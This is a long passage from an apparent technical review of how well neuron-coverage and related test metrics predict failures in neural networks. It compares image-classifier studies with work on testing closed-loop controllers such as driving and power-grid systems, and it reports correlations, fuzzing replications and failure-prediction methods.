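Suppose a network misclassifies 2% of images. A test set of 100 images will contain about two failures, and one of 1,000 will contain about 20. The larger set will usually also activate more neurons. A developer comparing the two would see higher coverage alongside more failures, even if coverage had no relation to failures among sets of the same size.

Researchers had already encountered this problem with ordinary software. Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage is not strongly correlated with test suite effectiveness*, studied Java programs and found only a low to moderate correlation between coverage and effectiveness once they controlled for the number of tests. Yan, Tao and colleagues (2020), in *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality*, describe the link between code coverage and software quality as well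 established. Both can be right, because programmers usually raise coverage by adding tests, and more tests find more bugs.

*Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the size effect on a network that classifies CIFAR-10 images. Its metric was k-multisection coverage, which counts the sections of each neuron's training range that the tests reach. With 5,000 ordinary test images, the score was 58.53%. Adding 5,000 adversarial examples raised it to 63.83%, while adding 5,000 more ordinary images instead raised it to 64.50%.

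Researchers had previously made only the first of these comparisons. They measured coverage on an original test set, added an equal number of adversarial examples, and treated the increase in coverage as evidence that the score responds to failures. Adding the same number of ordinary images might have produced the same increase.

Yan and colleagues found an even clearer case in one of their scores, which counts the distinct patterns formed by the two most active neurons in each layer. The score rose almost linearly as they added images, at nearly the same rate for adversarial and ordinary ones, so it was effectively a count of the images.

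### Correlations between test sets of equal size

To remove the size effect, Chen and colleagues compared only test sets with the same number of inputs. They studied seven coverage scores on nine combinations of network and data. For each combination and each method of making adversarial examples, they built 500 test sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 inputs). They chose the proportion of adversarial examples in each set at random, so the sets ranged from almost entirely ordinary to almost entirely adversarial.

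They then ranked the sets once by coverage and once by the share of adversarial examples, and calculated the rank correlation between the two. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Chen and colleagues call positive values below 0.4 weak.

The table shows their results for sets of 1,000 inputs. "Surprise" is the likelihood version of surprise coverage, which measures how unusual a test's activations are compared with those in training. For the mixed sets, the table gives the range across the methods of making adversarial examples. For sets of ordinary inputs alone, the correlation is with the share of inputs the network got wrong.

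| Data and network | k-multisection, mixed sets | Surprise, mixed sets | k-multisection, ordinary inputs | Surprise, ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, LeNet-5 | 0.14 to 0.58 | 0.91 to 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | −0.04 to 0.12 | −0.01 to 0.31 | −0.08 | −0.02 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 | −0.62 to −0.33 | 0.54 to 0.71 | 0.03 | −0.05 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-32 | −0.39 to −0.06 | −0.25 to −0.16 | −0.17 | −0.03 |
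| ImageNet, VGG-19 | −0.11 to 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.19 | 0.19 | −0.07 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | −0.24 to 0.24 | −0.04 to 0.01 | 0.08 | −0.21 |
| Steering, Dave | −0.43 to −0.03 | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| Steering, Chauffeur | −0.99 | 0.71 to 0.99 | −0.06 | 0.01 |
| Spoken words, DeepSpeech | −0.51 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

K-multisection coverage had a moderate or stronger positive correlation in only one of the 29 mixed-set results, and a negative correlation in 13. On the second steering network, the correlation was −0.99, so sets with more altered images reached fewer sections. Strong-activation coverage, which counts neurons that exceed their training maximum, did best of the five neuron-based scores, but its correlation was at least moderate in only five of the 29 results.

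Chen and colleagues also ran a smaller test of sign-sign coverage, the score adapted from aviation software. They used only one CIFAR-10 network and 200 test sets because the score takes a long time to compute. The correlation was −0.54, so the stricter definition of coverage did not help.

The strongest evidence that coverage scores predict failures comes from surprise coverage. Its correlation with the share of adversarial examples was moderate or better on five of the nine combinations, including both steering networks. It did poorly on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, where the networks make more mistakes. Chen and colleagues attribute this partly to the score comparing each input with training data from the class the network predicts, which is often the wrong class.

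The result also depended on the maximum surprise value that the score's buckets cover. Chen and colleagues first set this maximum to the highest value among all the test inputs, as the score's inventors had suggested to them. They then lowered it for four networks, excluding the most surprising tenth of the inputs.

With the lower maximum, the correlation fell from about 0.91 to between −0.23 and 0.08 on the digit network, and from 0.54–0.71 to about −0.85 on ResNet-20. A likely reason is that many adversarial examples now lay above the maximum and no longer filled a bucket. The maximum is meant to filter out irrelevant inputs, but there is no rule for choosing it, so a developer could get either result.

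The last two columns of the table matter most for a developer concerned with ordinary failures. Chen and colleagues calculated 61 correlations across all seven scores on sets of ordinary inputs. Of these, 45 were not statistically significant, 13 were weakly positive and 3 were negative.

Chen and colleagues explain this by the small number of ordinary errors. That fits the digit network, which gets about 13 of every 1,000 images wrong, but not the ImageNet networks, which get more than 300 wrong. Another explanation is that random sets of the same size are very alike. If a network is wrong 35% of the time, its error rate on a random set of 1,000 images is usually within about 3 percentage points of that, which leaves little difference for a coverage score to detect. Coverage might do better at comparing test sets that developers built in deliberately different ways.

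### Raising coverage on purpose

*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested what happens when a developer tries to increase coverage, which a correlation between existing test sets does not show. The researchers used two programs that generate adversarial examples by calculating how each pixel affects the network's error, then adjusting the image to increase that error. They added a second goal, which rewarded images that spread activation more evenly across a layer's neurons, and varied its weight.

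One experiment produced 2,095 test suites of 100 images each for eight networks. An altered image counted as a defect if it made the network give a wrong answer. Testing each network with two programs and four activation thresholds gave 64 correlations between neuron coverage and defects. Only two were strongly positive, both from the same digit network and the same program. Thirty-three were negative, and eight have no reported value.

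About 70% of the negative correlations were weak, so these figures do not show that coverage generally does harm. On one CIFAR-10 network, five of the eight correlations were moderately positive, between 0.52 and 0.59. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn only against making neuron coverage the objective of test generation, and say they do not consider it useless.

The average share of successful alterations fell from 65% when the coverage goal had no weight to 35% when it had the most. The experiment's design may explain part of this fall. The same pixel changes have to serve two goals, so giving more weight to one tends to weaken the other. Replacing the coverage goal with an unrelated goal might also have reduced the success rate.

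Higher coverage was also associated with less natural images in 44 of 64 results and with a narrower spread of predicted classes in 21. A grid developer who raised coverage in this way could similarly end up with many operating points that no real grid can reach.

Yan and colleagues compared DeepHunter, which is guided by coverage, with projected gradient descent (PGD), which searches directly for errors. DeepHunter changes an image's brightness, contrast or position, or rotates or blurs it, and uses coverage to select which changed images to develop further. PGD follows the slope of the network's error and does not use coverage. On eight networks, 62% to 94% of DeepHunter's images caused a wrong answer, compared with 89% to 100% of PGD's. PGD also made much smaller changes to the pixels.

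*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) replicated the earlier work and added satellite photographs, a larger network and a simpler gradient method. Gradient-based programs again caused significantly more wrong answers. DeepHunter did about equally well when the researchers restricted it to rotation and blurring as when they restricted it to direct changes to pixel values, which suggests that the difference did not arise because rotation and blurring are less effective.

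This comparison is useful to a developer only where gradients are available. PGD requires calculating how a small change in the input affects the error, which is easy for an image classifier but much harder when the outcome depends on a long grid simulation in which protection equipment suddenly disconnects lines. Coverage guidance might still work better than random search in such simulations, as it did when Yuan and colleagues used Neural Coverage to generate images.

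### Retraining on inputs that raise coverage

Coverage could also be useful if the inputs that raise it make better training data. Yan and colleagues tested this on eight networks that classify digits, photographs or house numbers. They generated adversarial examples, selected the 250 that raised coverage most, and added them to the training data. They repeated this ten times, so the final version of each network was trained on 2,500 extra images.

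Coverage rose as the researchers added images. They then measured each retrained network in 11 ways, including how often adversarial examples fooled it and how large the changes to the image had to be. None of these measures improved steadily as coverage increased. Most of the correlations between coverage and the quality measures were between -0.4 and 0.4.

This experiment could not separate the effect of higher coverage from the effect of adding failures to the training data. Yang and colleagues separated the two in their replication by comparing two groups of images that the network had misclassified, only one of which raised coverage. They also changed the procedure so that each round generated images against the latest version of the network, as a developer would.

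Yang and colleagues found no significant difference between the two groups on any of the 11 measures, with p-values between 0.079 and 0.487. (A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two groups were equivalent.) If covering new neurons made retraining more effective, the first group should have produced better networks. A small benefit could have gone undetected, but this is the most direct test of coverage in these retraining studies.

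Yan and colleagues also found that the benefit of retraining depended on which failures they counted. Retraining with coverage-guided images raised accuracy on similar images by about 1 to 7 percentage points for seven of the eight networks, and training failed on the eighth. Yet the seven retrained networks classified at most 1.1% of PGD's adversarial examples correctly. Networks trained against PGD classified 10% to 51% of them correctly, but often did worse than the original networks on the coverage-guided images.

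Yan and colleagues suggest that the two programs expose different weaknesses because they alter images differently. Yang and colleagues tested this by removing rotation, blurring and similar changes from DeepHunter, so that it altered only pixel values, as PGD does. Training with gradient-based examples still did not fix the failures that DeepHunter found.

### Failures with a common cause

All these studies count wrong answers, but many wrong answers can come from the same fault. A classifier trained on too few sevens with a crossbar might misread 200 of them. A test set with all 200 would have more failures than one with ten failures from ten different causes, although the developer would learn more from the second.

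Aghababaeyan, Abdellatif and colleagues (2021), in *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks through Test Case Diversity*, tried to count causes of failure instead. For six combinations of image dataset and network, they collected every misclassified image from the training and test data. A separate pretrained network, VGG-16, converted each image into a list of numbers, called features. They added the correct class and the class that the tested network had chosen to each list. They then compressed the lists, grouped similar ones into clusters, and treated each cluster as one fault.

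For one digit network, this procedure reduced more than 9,000 misclassified images to 85 clusters. To check whether the failures in a cluster had a common cause, the researchers added 85% of its images to the training data, retrained the network and tested it on the rest. On the ten largest clusters for one CIFAR-10 network, accuracy on the held-out images rose from zero to an average of 67%, while accuracy on other clusters rose to only 28%. A second network gave similar results, so the clusters do seem to group failures with a common cause, although retraining also corrected some misclassifications outside the chosen cluster.

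For each network, the researchers drew 60 random test sets at each of five sizes, from 100 to 1,000 ordinary images. They compared the number of fault clusters in each set with seven coverage scores. Only 18 of the 210 correlations were positive and statistically significant. K-multisection coverage had the most, with five out of 30.

At the usual significance threshold, chance would produce about five positive results in 210, so the 18 may include some real links. The experiment could also have missed weak links, because a correlation between 60 pairs of numbers has to reach about 0.25 to count as significant. But no score gave a result that a developer could rely on across networks and test-set sizes.

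### Diversity of the inputs

Aghababaeyan and colleagues had more success with a score that does not look inside the tested network. Geometric diversity measures how much space the test inputs span. If each row of a table V lists the features of one input, the score is

G = det(V × Vᵀ)

Here Vᵀ is V with its rows and columns swapped, and det is the determinant, which measures volume. For two inputs with two features each, G is the squared area of the parallelogram whose sides are their feature vectors.

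For example, if one operating point has 80% load and 20% wind and another has 20% load and 90% wind, the area they span is 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so G is 0.46. If the second point has 70% load and 30% wind instead, the area is only 0.10 and G is 0.01. Adding a third point makes G zero, because three points with two features each cannot span a volume. Developers therefore need at least as many features as test inputs. A duplicate input also makes G zero.

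Geometric diversity correlated positively and significantly with the number of fault clusters in all 30 combinations of network, data and test-set size. The correlations were modest, mostly between 0.25 and 0.4. With a correlation of 0.3, diversity accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the test sets' ranking by faults found. Diversity had little relation to coverage, since only 13 of 175 correlations between them were positive and significant.

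This success may partly reflect how the researchers defined a fault. They used VGG-16 features both to measure diversity and to form the fault clusters, so a test set with more varied features might cover more clusters for that reason alone. To check for this, they grouped all the test images, including correctly classified ones, and counted how many groups each set reached. This count had no significant positive correlation with faults in any of the eight checks, which makes the problem less likely but does not rule it out.

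In preliminary experiments, neither diversity nor coverage correlated significantly with the share of misclassified images. The apparent advantage of diversity therefore depends on counting groups of similar failures as single faults. Counting this way suits a developer who wants to find different problems, but is less suitable for one who needs to estimate how often the network will fail.

Geometric diversity can be calculated before running the network, and it was generally faster to compute than the coverage scores. However, it stays the same when a developer retrains the network, even if the new version has different weaknesses. For a power grid, the developer would also have to choose the features, perhaps from loads, generator outputs and line flows, because an image network could not supply them.

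According to Kim and colleagues, input distribution coverage, another score based on inputs, is strongly correlated with finding faults. It compresses each input to a few features and measures how many combinations of feature values the tests include. They also describe neuron path coverage, which follows the paths through a network that lead to its decisions, much as path coverage follows a program's control flow. None of the correlation studies described here tested either score.

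### Disagreement over what counts as a failure

Most of the evidence for and against coverage uses adversarial examples as failures. They are easy to produce in large numbers, and their correct labels are known because the original images are already labeled. But they are constructed to mislead the network, so they can show whether it resists an attacker, while a grid operator may care more about how it performs on a cold evening that the training data did not include.

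Whether a coverage score appears to predict failures can depend on which failures are counted. On Chen and colleagues' digit network, surprise coverage had a correlation of 0.91 or more with the share of adversarial examples, but only 0.12 with errors on ordinary images.

The method of making adversarial examples also affects the results. Three of the four methods that Chen and colleagues used on images are designed to keep the changes as small as possible. The fourth, a simple gradient method, is not, and its examples often pushed neurons further beyond their training range. Scores that count such extreme activations therefore tended to look better with this method, perhaps because they were detecting unrealistic images.

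The case for Neural Coverage, which measures how neurons' activations vary together, depends partly on a similar choice. Yuan and colleagues expected a good score to rank test sets by their ability to reveal faults. Sets of successful adversarial examples would then score above the original 10,000 test images, which would score above 1,000 images with adversarial changes too weak to alter the network's answers. Only Neural Coverage produced both rankings, and they concluded that the other scores respond to unusual images rather than faults.

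Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption that test sets exposing more failures should score higher on coverage. A small set of tests that all expose failures may reach little of a program, while a large set that reaches nearly all of it may expose none. Similarly, testing a grid controller on ten past blackouts might reveal more failures than testing it on thousands of calm hours from every season, even if the calm hours score higher on coverage. Kim and colleagues argue that a good test set needs both ordinary and extreme cases, so a score that favours extreme cases is not necessarily a better measure of coverage.

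They also argue that altered images can be useful even if the network still classifies them correctly. The alterations can move an image closer to the boundary between two classes, where a later version of the network might make a mistake.

Kim and colleagues tested this with mutants, which are versions of a network with deliberate defects that imitate developers' mistakes, such as a badly chosen training setting. A test set "kills" a mutant if its results reveal the defect. Of 101 mutants trained on CIFAR-10, the original test images killed 44, and images with adversarial changes that left the network's predictions the same killed 46.

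The difference of two mutants on one data set is too small to show that altered images are generally better, but it is enough to show that the order Yuan and colleagues assumed does not always hold. The experiment also used a third definition of a fault, after adversarial examples and clusters of errors, and there is little reason to expect a coverage score to predict all three equally well.

Kim and colleagues recommend comparing coverage scores on many kinds of faults, including real mistakes that developers have made. A comprehensive collection of such faults does not yet exist. Alternatively, they suggest building a series of test sets, each containing the previous one, so that later sets are at least as strong. Because the later sets would also be larger, size would again affect the results, so researchers would also have to compare each addition with the same number of randomly chosen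 tests.

### How a covered neuron can hide a failure

Yan and colleagues offer one reason for the weak link between coverage and failures. A statement in an ordinary program usually does a distinct job, so running it for the first time tests something new. A neuron may not do a distinct job, since the network's behaviour may depend on the whole pattern of activations, and activating one more neuron might hardly change it.

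A network can also fail in parts of its activation space that ordinary tests have already covered. Yan and colleagues modified a gradient-based program to limit the change in coverage while it searched for adversarial examples, and it still found them almost 100% of the time on every network they tested.

A covered region can still contain undetected failures, because one test is enough to cover it. Suppose the range of load and wind conditions is divided into 100 cells, and a grid controller fails in 1% of one cell and nowhere else. Testing one random scenario per cell gives 100% coverage but a 1% chance of finding the failure. Testing 100 random scenarios per cell raises that chance to 63% without changing the coverage score.

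A test that reaches a fault may not expose it. In 1992, Jeffrey Voas set out three conditions for a test to reveal a fault in ordinary software. The test must run the faulty code (execution), the code must produce a wrong internal value (infection), and the wrong value must affect the output (propagation). Statement coverage measures only execution, which almost any input achieves in a neural network.

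The load-and-wind neuron from the earlier examples, max(0, 2L − 3W − 1), illustrates all three conditions. Suppose the constant should have been −0.8 instead of −1, and the controller switches a line if the neuron's activation is above 0.1.

| Load | Wind | Activation | Correct activation | Controller's action | Correct action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0 | Wait | Wait |
| 90% | 20% | 0.2 | 0.4 | Switch | Switch |
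| 80% | 20% | 0 | 0.2 | Wait | Switch |

The first test runs the faulty formula without producing a wrong value. The second activates the neuron and produces a wrong value, but the controller still takes the correct action. Only the third exposes the fault, and it leaves the neuron inactive. A developer who used neuron coverage to choose between the last two tests would discard the one that fails.

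The controller fails at about 3.3% of operating points drawn evenly from all values of load and wind. It still takes the correct action at 81% of the points that activate the neuron. More than half of the failing points do not activate the neuron, so finding them does not raise the neuron coverage score.

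## Coverage tests on controllers that run in closed loop

A grid controller runs in closed loop, meaning that its actions help determine the operating point it receives next. When it switches a line out, for example, the power flows through other lines. An image classifier's answer, by contrast, has no effect on the next image. Recorded operating points cannot reproduce closed-loop operation because they show the states that followed human dispatchers' decisions, and a learned controller that acts differently may soon reach states outside the records.

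### From single outputs to whole runs

In closed loop, one wrong output often does no harm. In *MDPFuzz*, Pang, Yuan and Wang (2021) tested a learned driving controller that had won a track of a competition in the CARLA driving simulator. They forced it to steer hard left or hard right in randomly chosen frames of ten-second, 100-frame runs. None of 1,000 runs with one forced frame ended in a collision, compared with 2.3% of runs with ten forced frames and 11.5% of runs with 50. A test that checked each frame separately would have counted 50 errors in each run with 50 forced frames, although almost nine in ten of those runs ended without a collision.

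The forced errors pointed left or right, so some may have cancelled out, but a controller's own errors may all point the same way. If a grid controller discharges an extra 1% of a battery's capacity every hour, no single error is serious, but after two days the battery holds 48% of its capacity less than planned and may be empty when the evening peak arrives.

Failure is therefore a property of a whole run, or episode, and the developer needs a rule for deciding which runs failed. The training reward is not enough. In *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2022) point out that a car can earn a higher reward by ignoring stop signs, because it arrives sooner. They count any run that contains an unsafe state as a failure, whatever its reward.

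### What a run can cover

The simplest score for a set of runs is the share of cells that at least one run visits. A developer can also count state-action pairs, meaning each cell and each action the controller took there. With 100 cells and five actions, there are 500 possible pairs.

Neither score depends on order. In one example, protection equipment disconnects a line that carries more than its rating for two consecutive quarter-hours. The controller's only input is the present loading, and it always waits in these two runs.

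| Quarter-hour | Loading in run A | Loading in run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110% | 80% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 110% | 110% |
| 4 | 80% | 110% |
| Result | Line stays in service | Protection disconnects the line |

Each run has two quarter-hours at 110% and two at 80%, with the same action throughout, so their state coverage and state-action coverage are identical. Only run B contains the step from 110% to 110%, so a developer who counted pairs of consecutive states would see that run A had left this pair untested.

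Order matters here because loading alone does not fully describe the state. If the developer added the time since the overload began to that description, run B would reach a state that run A does not. But it is hard to know in advance which parts of the history matter, and counting sequences of cells quickly becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. One hundred cells form 10,000 pairs of consecutive cells and a million triples, although many of these are physically impossible.

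Zolfagharian and colleagues reduce the number of states by grouping those that the controller rates alike. Their controllers estimate a value Q(s, a), the total future reward expected from taking action a in state s. Two states belong to the same group if, for every action a,

⌈Q(s₁, a)/d⌉ = ⌈Q(s₂, a)/d⌉

The brackets mean rounding up, and d sets how coarse the groups are. Suppose a controller values "wait" and "switch" at 7.2 and 5.6 in one state and at 7.9 and 5.1 in another. With d = 1, both states round to 8 and 6 and share a group, but with d = 0.5 they fall into different groups. The weakness is that if a controller wrongly gives a dangerous state the same values as a safe one, the two end up in the same group.

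Activation scores can also include time. For example, a simple rule could count the neuron for high load and low wind as covered only after it had stayed active for four consecutive quarter-hours. Covering it would then take a period such as a still winter evening rather than a brief lull in the wind.

*WM-Cov* (Cui, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts driving runs by both context and what happened, using operating conditions, interaction type, risk level, behaviour and kind of failure. Its score includes pairs of categories, such as an interaction type together with a risk level, because many driving failures arise from a combination of context and behaviour.

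### Searching for a violated requirement

For physical systems, engineers often write the rule for a run as a formula about signals over time. A program can then calculate the run's robustness, which is positive if the run meets the requirement and negative if it violates it. If a 50-hertz grid must stay within 0.2 hertz of its nominal frequency, the robustness is

smallest value over the run of (0.2 − |frequency − 50|)

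A run whose worst deviation is 0.15 hertz has a robustness of 0.05, and one whose worst deviation is 0.26 hertz has a robustness of −0.06. Falsification programs change the inputs to bring the robustness below zero.

*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifAI as the first program to add coverage to this search for systems with neural network controllers. An outer loop keeps a queue of input signals and prioritizes those that raise a time-aware coverage score. An inner loop makes small changes to a promising signal to reduce its robustness. The outer loop moves the search elsewhere so that the inner loop does not keep improving signals that never lead to a violation.

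Falsification without such help can struggle with learned controllers. The benchmark *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) compared four existing falsification algorithms on AI-controlled physical systems. None was best on every system, and the established methods failed to handle several. The benchmark labels a system falsifiable if any of the algorithms finds a failure. If none does, the system may be safe, or it may have failures that the algorithms cannot find.

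### MDPFuzz and its replication

MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a program that repeatedly makes small changes to earlier tests and runs the results. It changes only the initial state, such as the starting positions of 100 cars, because a change to a later frame could create a sequence that cannot occur. The program keeps a changed test for further development if the run earned a lower reward than its parent, or if its sequence of states was unlike earlier ones. It measures the second property by the density

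p(s₀) × Π p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)/p(sₜ)

Here p(sₜ) estimates how common a state was in earlier runs, and p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) estimates how common the step to the next state was. Both come from mixtures of bell-shaped distributions. A low density means the run took unusual steps. Calculating the density took 0.25 seconds per run, compared with 54 seconds for measuring the distance to each of 1,000 stored runs.

Pang and colleagues used MDPFuzz to test five controllers for 12 hours each: two for cars, one for aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), one for a group of agents that must not collide, and one for a walking robot. It found an average of 81 to 162 crashes, depending on the controller. A version without the density score found fewer, so Pang and colleagues concluded that looking for new sequences makes the search more effective.

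They also retrained the aircraft networks on the crashes they had found. A new 12-hour search then found 29 crashes, down from 139, and the average reward on 3,000 ordinary starts hardly changed. Both counts come from the same search method, which may miss new failures that retraining introduced.

In *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024) reached a different conclusion about coverage after correcting errors in the original program. In the multi-agent task, for example, the program stored the final state of a run instead of the initial state, so later tests could start from a crash. With the errors corrected, the version without coverage guidance found more failures on three of the four tasks they reran.

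They then reimplemented both versions from the published description and added random testing, which the original experiments lacked. They ran each method on seven tasks with a limit of 5,000 tests, counting the tests used to build the fuzzers' starting pool. Both fuzzers found more failures than random testing on six tasks and tied with it on the seventh, which was to land a simulated spacecraft.

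The version without coverage guidance always found at least as many failures as MDPFuzz. It found 175% more on the aircraft task and 33% more on the driving task. Calculating coverage also more than doubled the total running time on every task except driving, where the simulation was slow. Mazouni and Gotlieb tried 20 combinations of two settings, and three values of the density threshold, but none justified the extra calculation.

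This evidence, the most direct on the question, suggests that coverage guidance does not help more in closed loop than on images. Guided search clearly beat random testing, but the useful guidance came from falling rewards and from sensitivity (how much a small change to the initial state alters the reward). The result applies to only one density score, and coverage guidance might help more with a better description of a run.

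The density formula may be one reason for the poor results. Mazouni and Gotlieb observed that most of its values were close to either zero or infinity. The formula multiplies one ratio per time step, so small deviations from 1 compound. If every ratio is 1.01, the product is 2.7 after 100 steps and about 10³⁵ after 8,064 steps, the length of the grid simulations that Zetto and colleagues used. If every ratio is 0.99, the product after 8,064 steps is about 10⁻³⁵. On runs that long, the threshold would hardly separate new sequences from familiar ones.

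### Other searches at equal cost

STARLA, a program by Zolfagharian and colleagues, searches for failures without a coverage target. It trains a model to predict whether a run will fail, based on the groups of states in the run. A genetic algorithm then repeatedly selects promising runs, recombines them and alters them. With the same number of runs, STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing on two standard problems, balancing a pole on a cart and driving a weak car up a hill. Both problems have few variables, so the result may not hold for a grid with hundreds.

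*DiCriTest* (Chu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) uses coverage to choose tests. It divides the space of initial conditions into cells and records how many tests and how many critical scenarios each cell has had. A critical scenario is one in which the controller fails its task or exceeds the permitted number of attempts. The program makes small changes to earlier tests as long as these keep producing critical scenarios. When the yield drops below a threshold, it moves to untested cells, preferably next to cells with many critical scenarios.

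The table shows how many more critical scenarios DiCriTest found than two other methods did with the same number of tests. The last three columns give each method's coverage, in cells.

| Task | More than random | More than MDPFuzz | Cells, random | Cells, MDPFuzz | Cells, DiCriTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 172% | 22% | 303 | 98 | 135 |
| Multi-agent navigation | 114% | 31% | 783 | 473 | 645 |
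| Walking robot | 37% | 20% | 110 | 123 | 151 |

On two driving tasks, DiCriTest found 183% and 25% more critical scenarios than MDPFuzz. Chu and colleagues did not run random tests on these two tasks. The average gain over MDPFuzz was 56%, but much of that comes from the 183% gain. The other four gains were between 20% and 31%.

Random testing reached the most cells on two of the three tasks but found the fewest critical scenarios on all three, so on those two tasks a developer who chose a method by coverage would have picked the worst one at finding critical scenarios.

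The same figures can also favour random testing. The formula in *DiCriTest* counts every cell with a test, but the table it comes from describes the diversity of critical scenarios. If the reported cells are those with at least one critical scenario, then on the aircraft task random testing found about 358 failures in 303 cells, MDPFuzz about 799 in 98, and DiCriTest 973 in 135. Random testing would then have found fewer but more varied failures than the guided searches. Mazouni and Gotlieb saw a similar pattern in plots of two of their tasks, where random tests revealed a wide range of failures and the fuzzers concentrated on certain clusters.

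Another experiment on the aircraft task varied how DiCriTest chooses among untested cells. It found 752 critical scenarios when it chose freely and 820 when it always chose cells next to known critical ones. Choosing these neighbours 80% of the time gave the best result, 973, but choosing them 20% to 60% of the time gave only 585 to 718. Because the results are so uneven, it is hard to say how much of DiCriTest's advantage comes from seeking untested cells.

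### Predictors trained on earlier versions

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) reports that random testing can miss a well-trained controller's failures altogether, even when testing uses as much computation as training. The paper's remedy uses the failures that the controller made during training, when it was weaker.

During training, the developer records the initial conditions of each run, how far training had progressed, and whether the run failed. The developer then trains a second neural network on these records to predict failure. To test the finished controller, a program draws many initial conditions, scores them with the predictor, and simulates only the one with the highest score. This saves time because scoring a condition takes almost no time compared with simulating a run.

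Replaying the old failures is usually less effective because the controller has since learned to handle them. The predictor can also identify nearby conditions that did not occur in training.

Vardhan and Sztipanovits (2022), in *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers*, tested this method independently on a car that had to brake for an obstacle. In the harder version, the road had a patch whose grip, size and position varied. They trained the controller for 15,000 runs. Across 100 searches, random testing needed an average of 22,252 runs to find a failure, and the predictor needed 36.

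At that failure rate, a developer who tested the controller on 15,000 random runs would have about a 51% chance of seeing no failure. In a simpler version with uniform grip, random testing took 10,738 runs on average and the predictor took six.

These gains are far larger than any reported in the coverage experiments. The predictor concentrates tests where weaker versions of the controller failed, rather than spreading them out. This works well if the finished controller still has a milder form of the same weakness.

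Vardhan and Sztipanovits found that the predictor's performance varied greatly with the training process. Reinforcement learning does not improve a controller steadily, and a later version may fail in conditions that an earlier one handled. A grid controller might fail on frosty evenings early in training, then learn to handle them while becoming worse on stormy nights. A predictor trained on the early failures would direct tests towards frosty evenings instead of stormy nights. Limiting the size of each training step to make improvement smoother had only a small effect.

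The developer also has to decide which failures to learn from. A controller fails nearly everywhere early in training, so Vardhan and Sztipanovits used only failures from the last phase. They also tried fitting a mixture of bell-shaped distributions to the recorded failures and drawing new initial conditions from it. In ten searches on the harder road, this method found a failure in an average of six runs, compared with 24 for the predictor. A developer can add failures from other sources, such as accident records or an expert's list, and refit the mixture whenever a test fails. Both methods stop at the first failure, so their speed does not show how many kinds of failure remain.

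### What a trained planner has seen

Coverage can also describe the training data. Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, tried to predict where a learned driving planner would do badly from how often it had seen similar scenes. They described each scene by nine patterns, such as "approaching an intersection" or "vehicle ahead", and counted how often each combination occurred in training. If a combination occurred c times and the developer considers n times enough,

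coverage = min(n, c)/n

competence = coverage × (1 − complexity)

Complexity runs from 0 to 1 and rises with the variety of objects, the number of obstacles, and the speed and closeness of other road users. A combination that occurred 500 times when 2,000 would be enough has a coverage of 0.25. If its complexity is 0.4, its competence is 0.15.

Braat and colleagues tested the planner, which had learned from drives in Singapore, on drives in Boston. Higher competence scores went with smaller errors, but the correlations were only about −0.1, so competence accounted for roughly 1% of the variation in error. Plans that ended more than two metres from the human driver's position were even more common at middle competence scores than at the lowest ones.

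This test ran in open loop. The planner proposed a path for each recorded scene, but the car then continued along the human driver's path, so small errors could not build up. The test therefore does not show whether coverage of the training data would predict crashes better or worse than it predicts these errors.

### Simulators that are themselves learned

Developers have begun to test driving controllers in world models, neural networks that generate the car's surroundings and update them in response to what the car does. A world model can produce scenes that nobody programmed, but it can also produce events that could not happen. It may also generate a different scene from the one requested, such as vehicles in daylight when the developer asked for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night.

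Cui and colleagues therefore separate the conditions that the developer requested, those that the simulator produced, and those with valid evidence. Their score for the last is

valid coverage = (requested conditions with at least one valid run) / (requested conditions)

If the developer requests 20 conditions and the simulator produces 16, but four of these appear only in runs with simulation errors, the valid coverage is 12/20, or 60%. The method also labels repeated failures as duplicates.

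They first applied the method to 1,219 events from a traffic simulator. Of these, 230 were valid failures of the driving system, 299 were valid dangerous situations, and 690 were artifacts, such as an emergency stop where two pieces of the map did not connect. They also built a mixed set of events to imitate the output of a world model. The table shows the results of using different rules to select 100 events from each set.

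| Selection rule | Valid failures, traffic simulator | Artifacts, traffic simulator | Valid failures, mixed set | Artifacts, mixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 55 | 71 | 7 |
| Coverage only | 17 | 58 | 47 | 2 |
| Risk only | 100 | 0 | 61 | 25 |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 76 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone found two more valid failures than random selection in one set and 24 fewer in the other. Artifacts are often unlike anything else in the data, so they can raise a coverage score computed without checking validity.

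WM-Cov's own results look better than they would in practice. Its selection rule penalizes events labelled as artifacts, which partly explains its score of zero artifacts. All the events had also already been run, whereas a developer usually has to choose a scenario before knowing its outcome. When Cui and colleagues checked the labels on 141 events, only 41% matched exactly, mainly because of disagreement over what counted as a duplicate, though the labels for artifacts all matched.

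They also tried the method on an actual world model, WorldDreamer, with two driving planners. Of 360 requested runs, 304 completed and 56 were partial. Nearly all the five-second runs completed, but only 58 of one planner's 90 runs of 7.5 seconds did. In one group of 15 runs, the planner never responded. Counting every requested run as a test would have treated those 15 as evidence about a planner that had not acted. The experiment measured only whether the runs were usable, not how safely the planners drove.

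### Few tests on grid controllers

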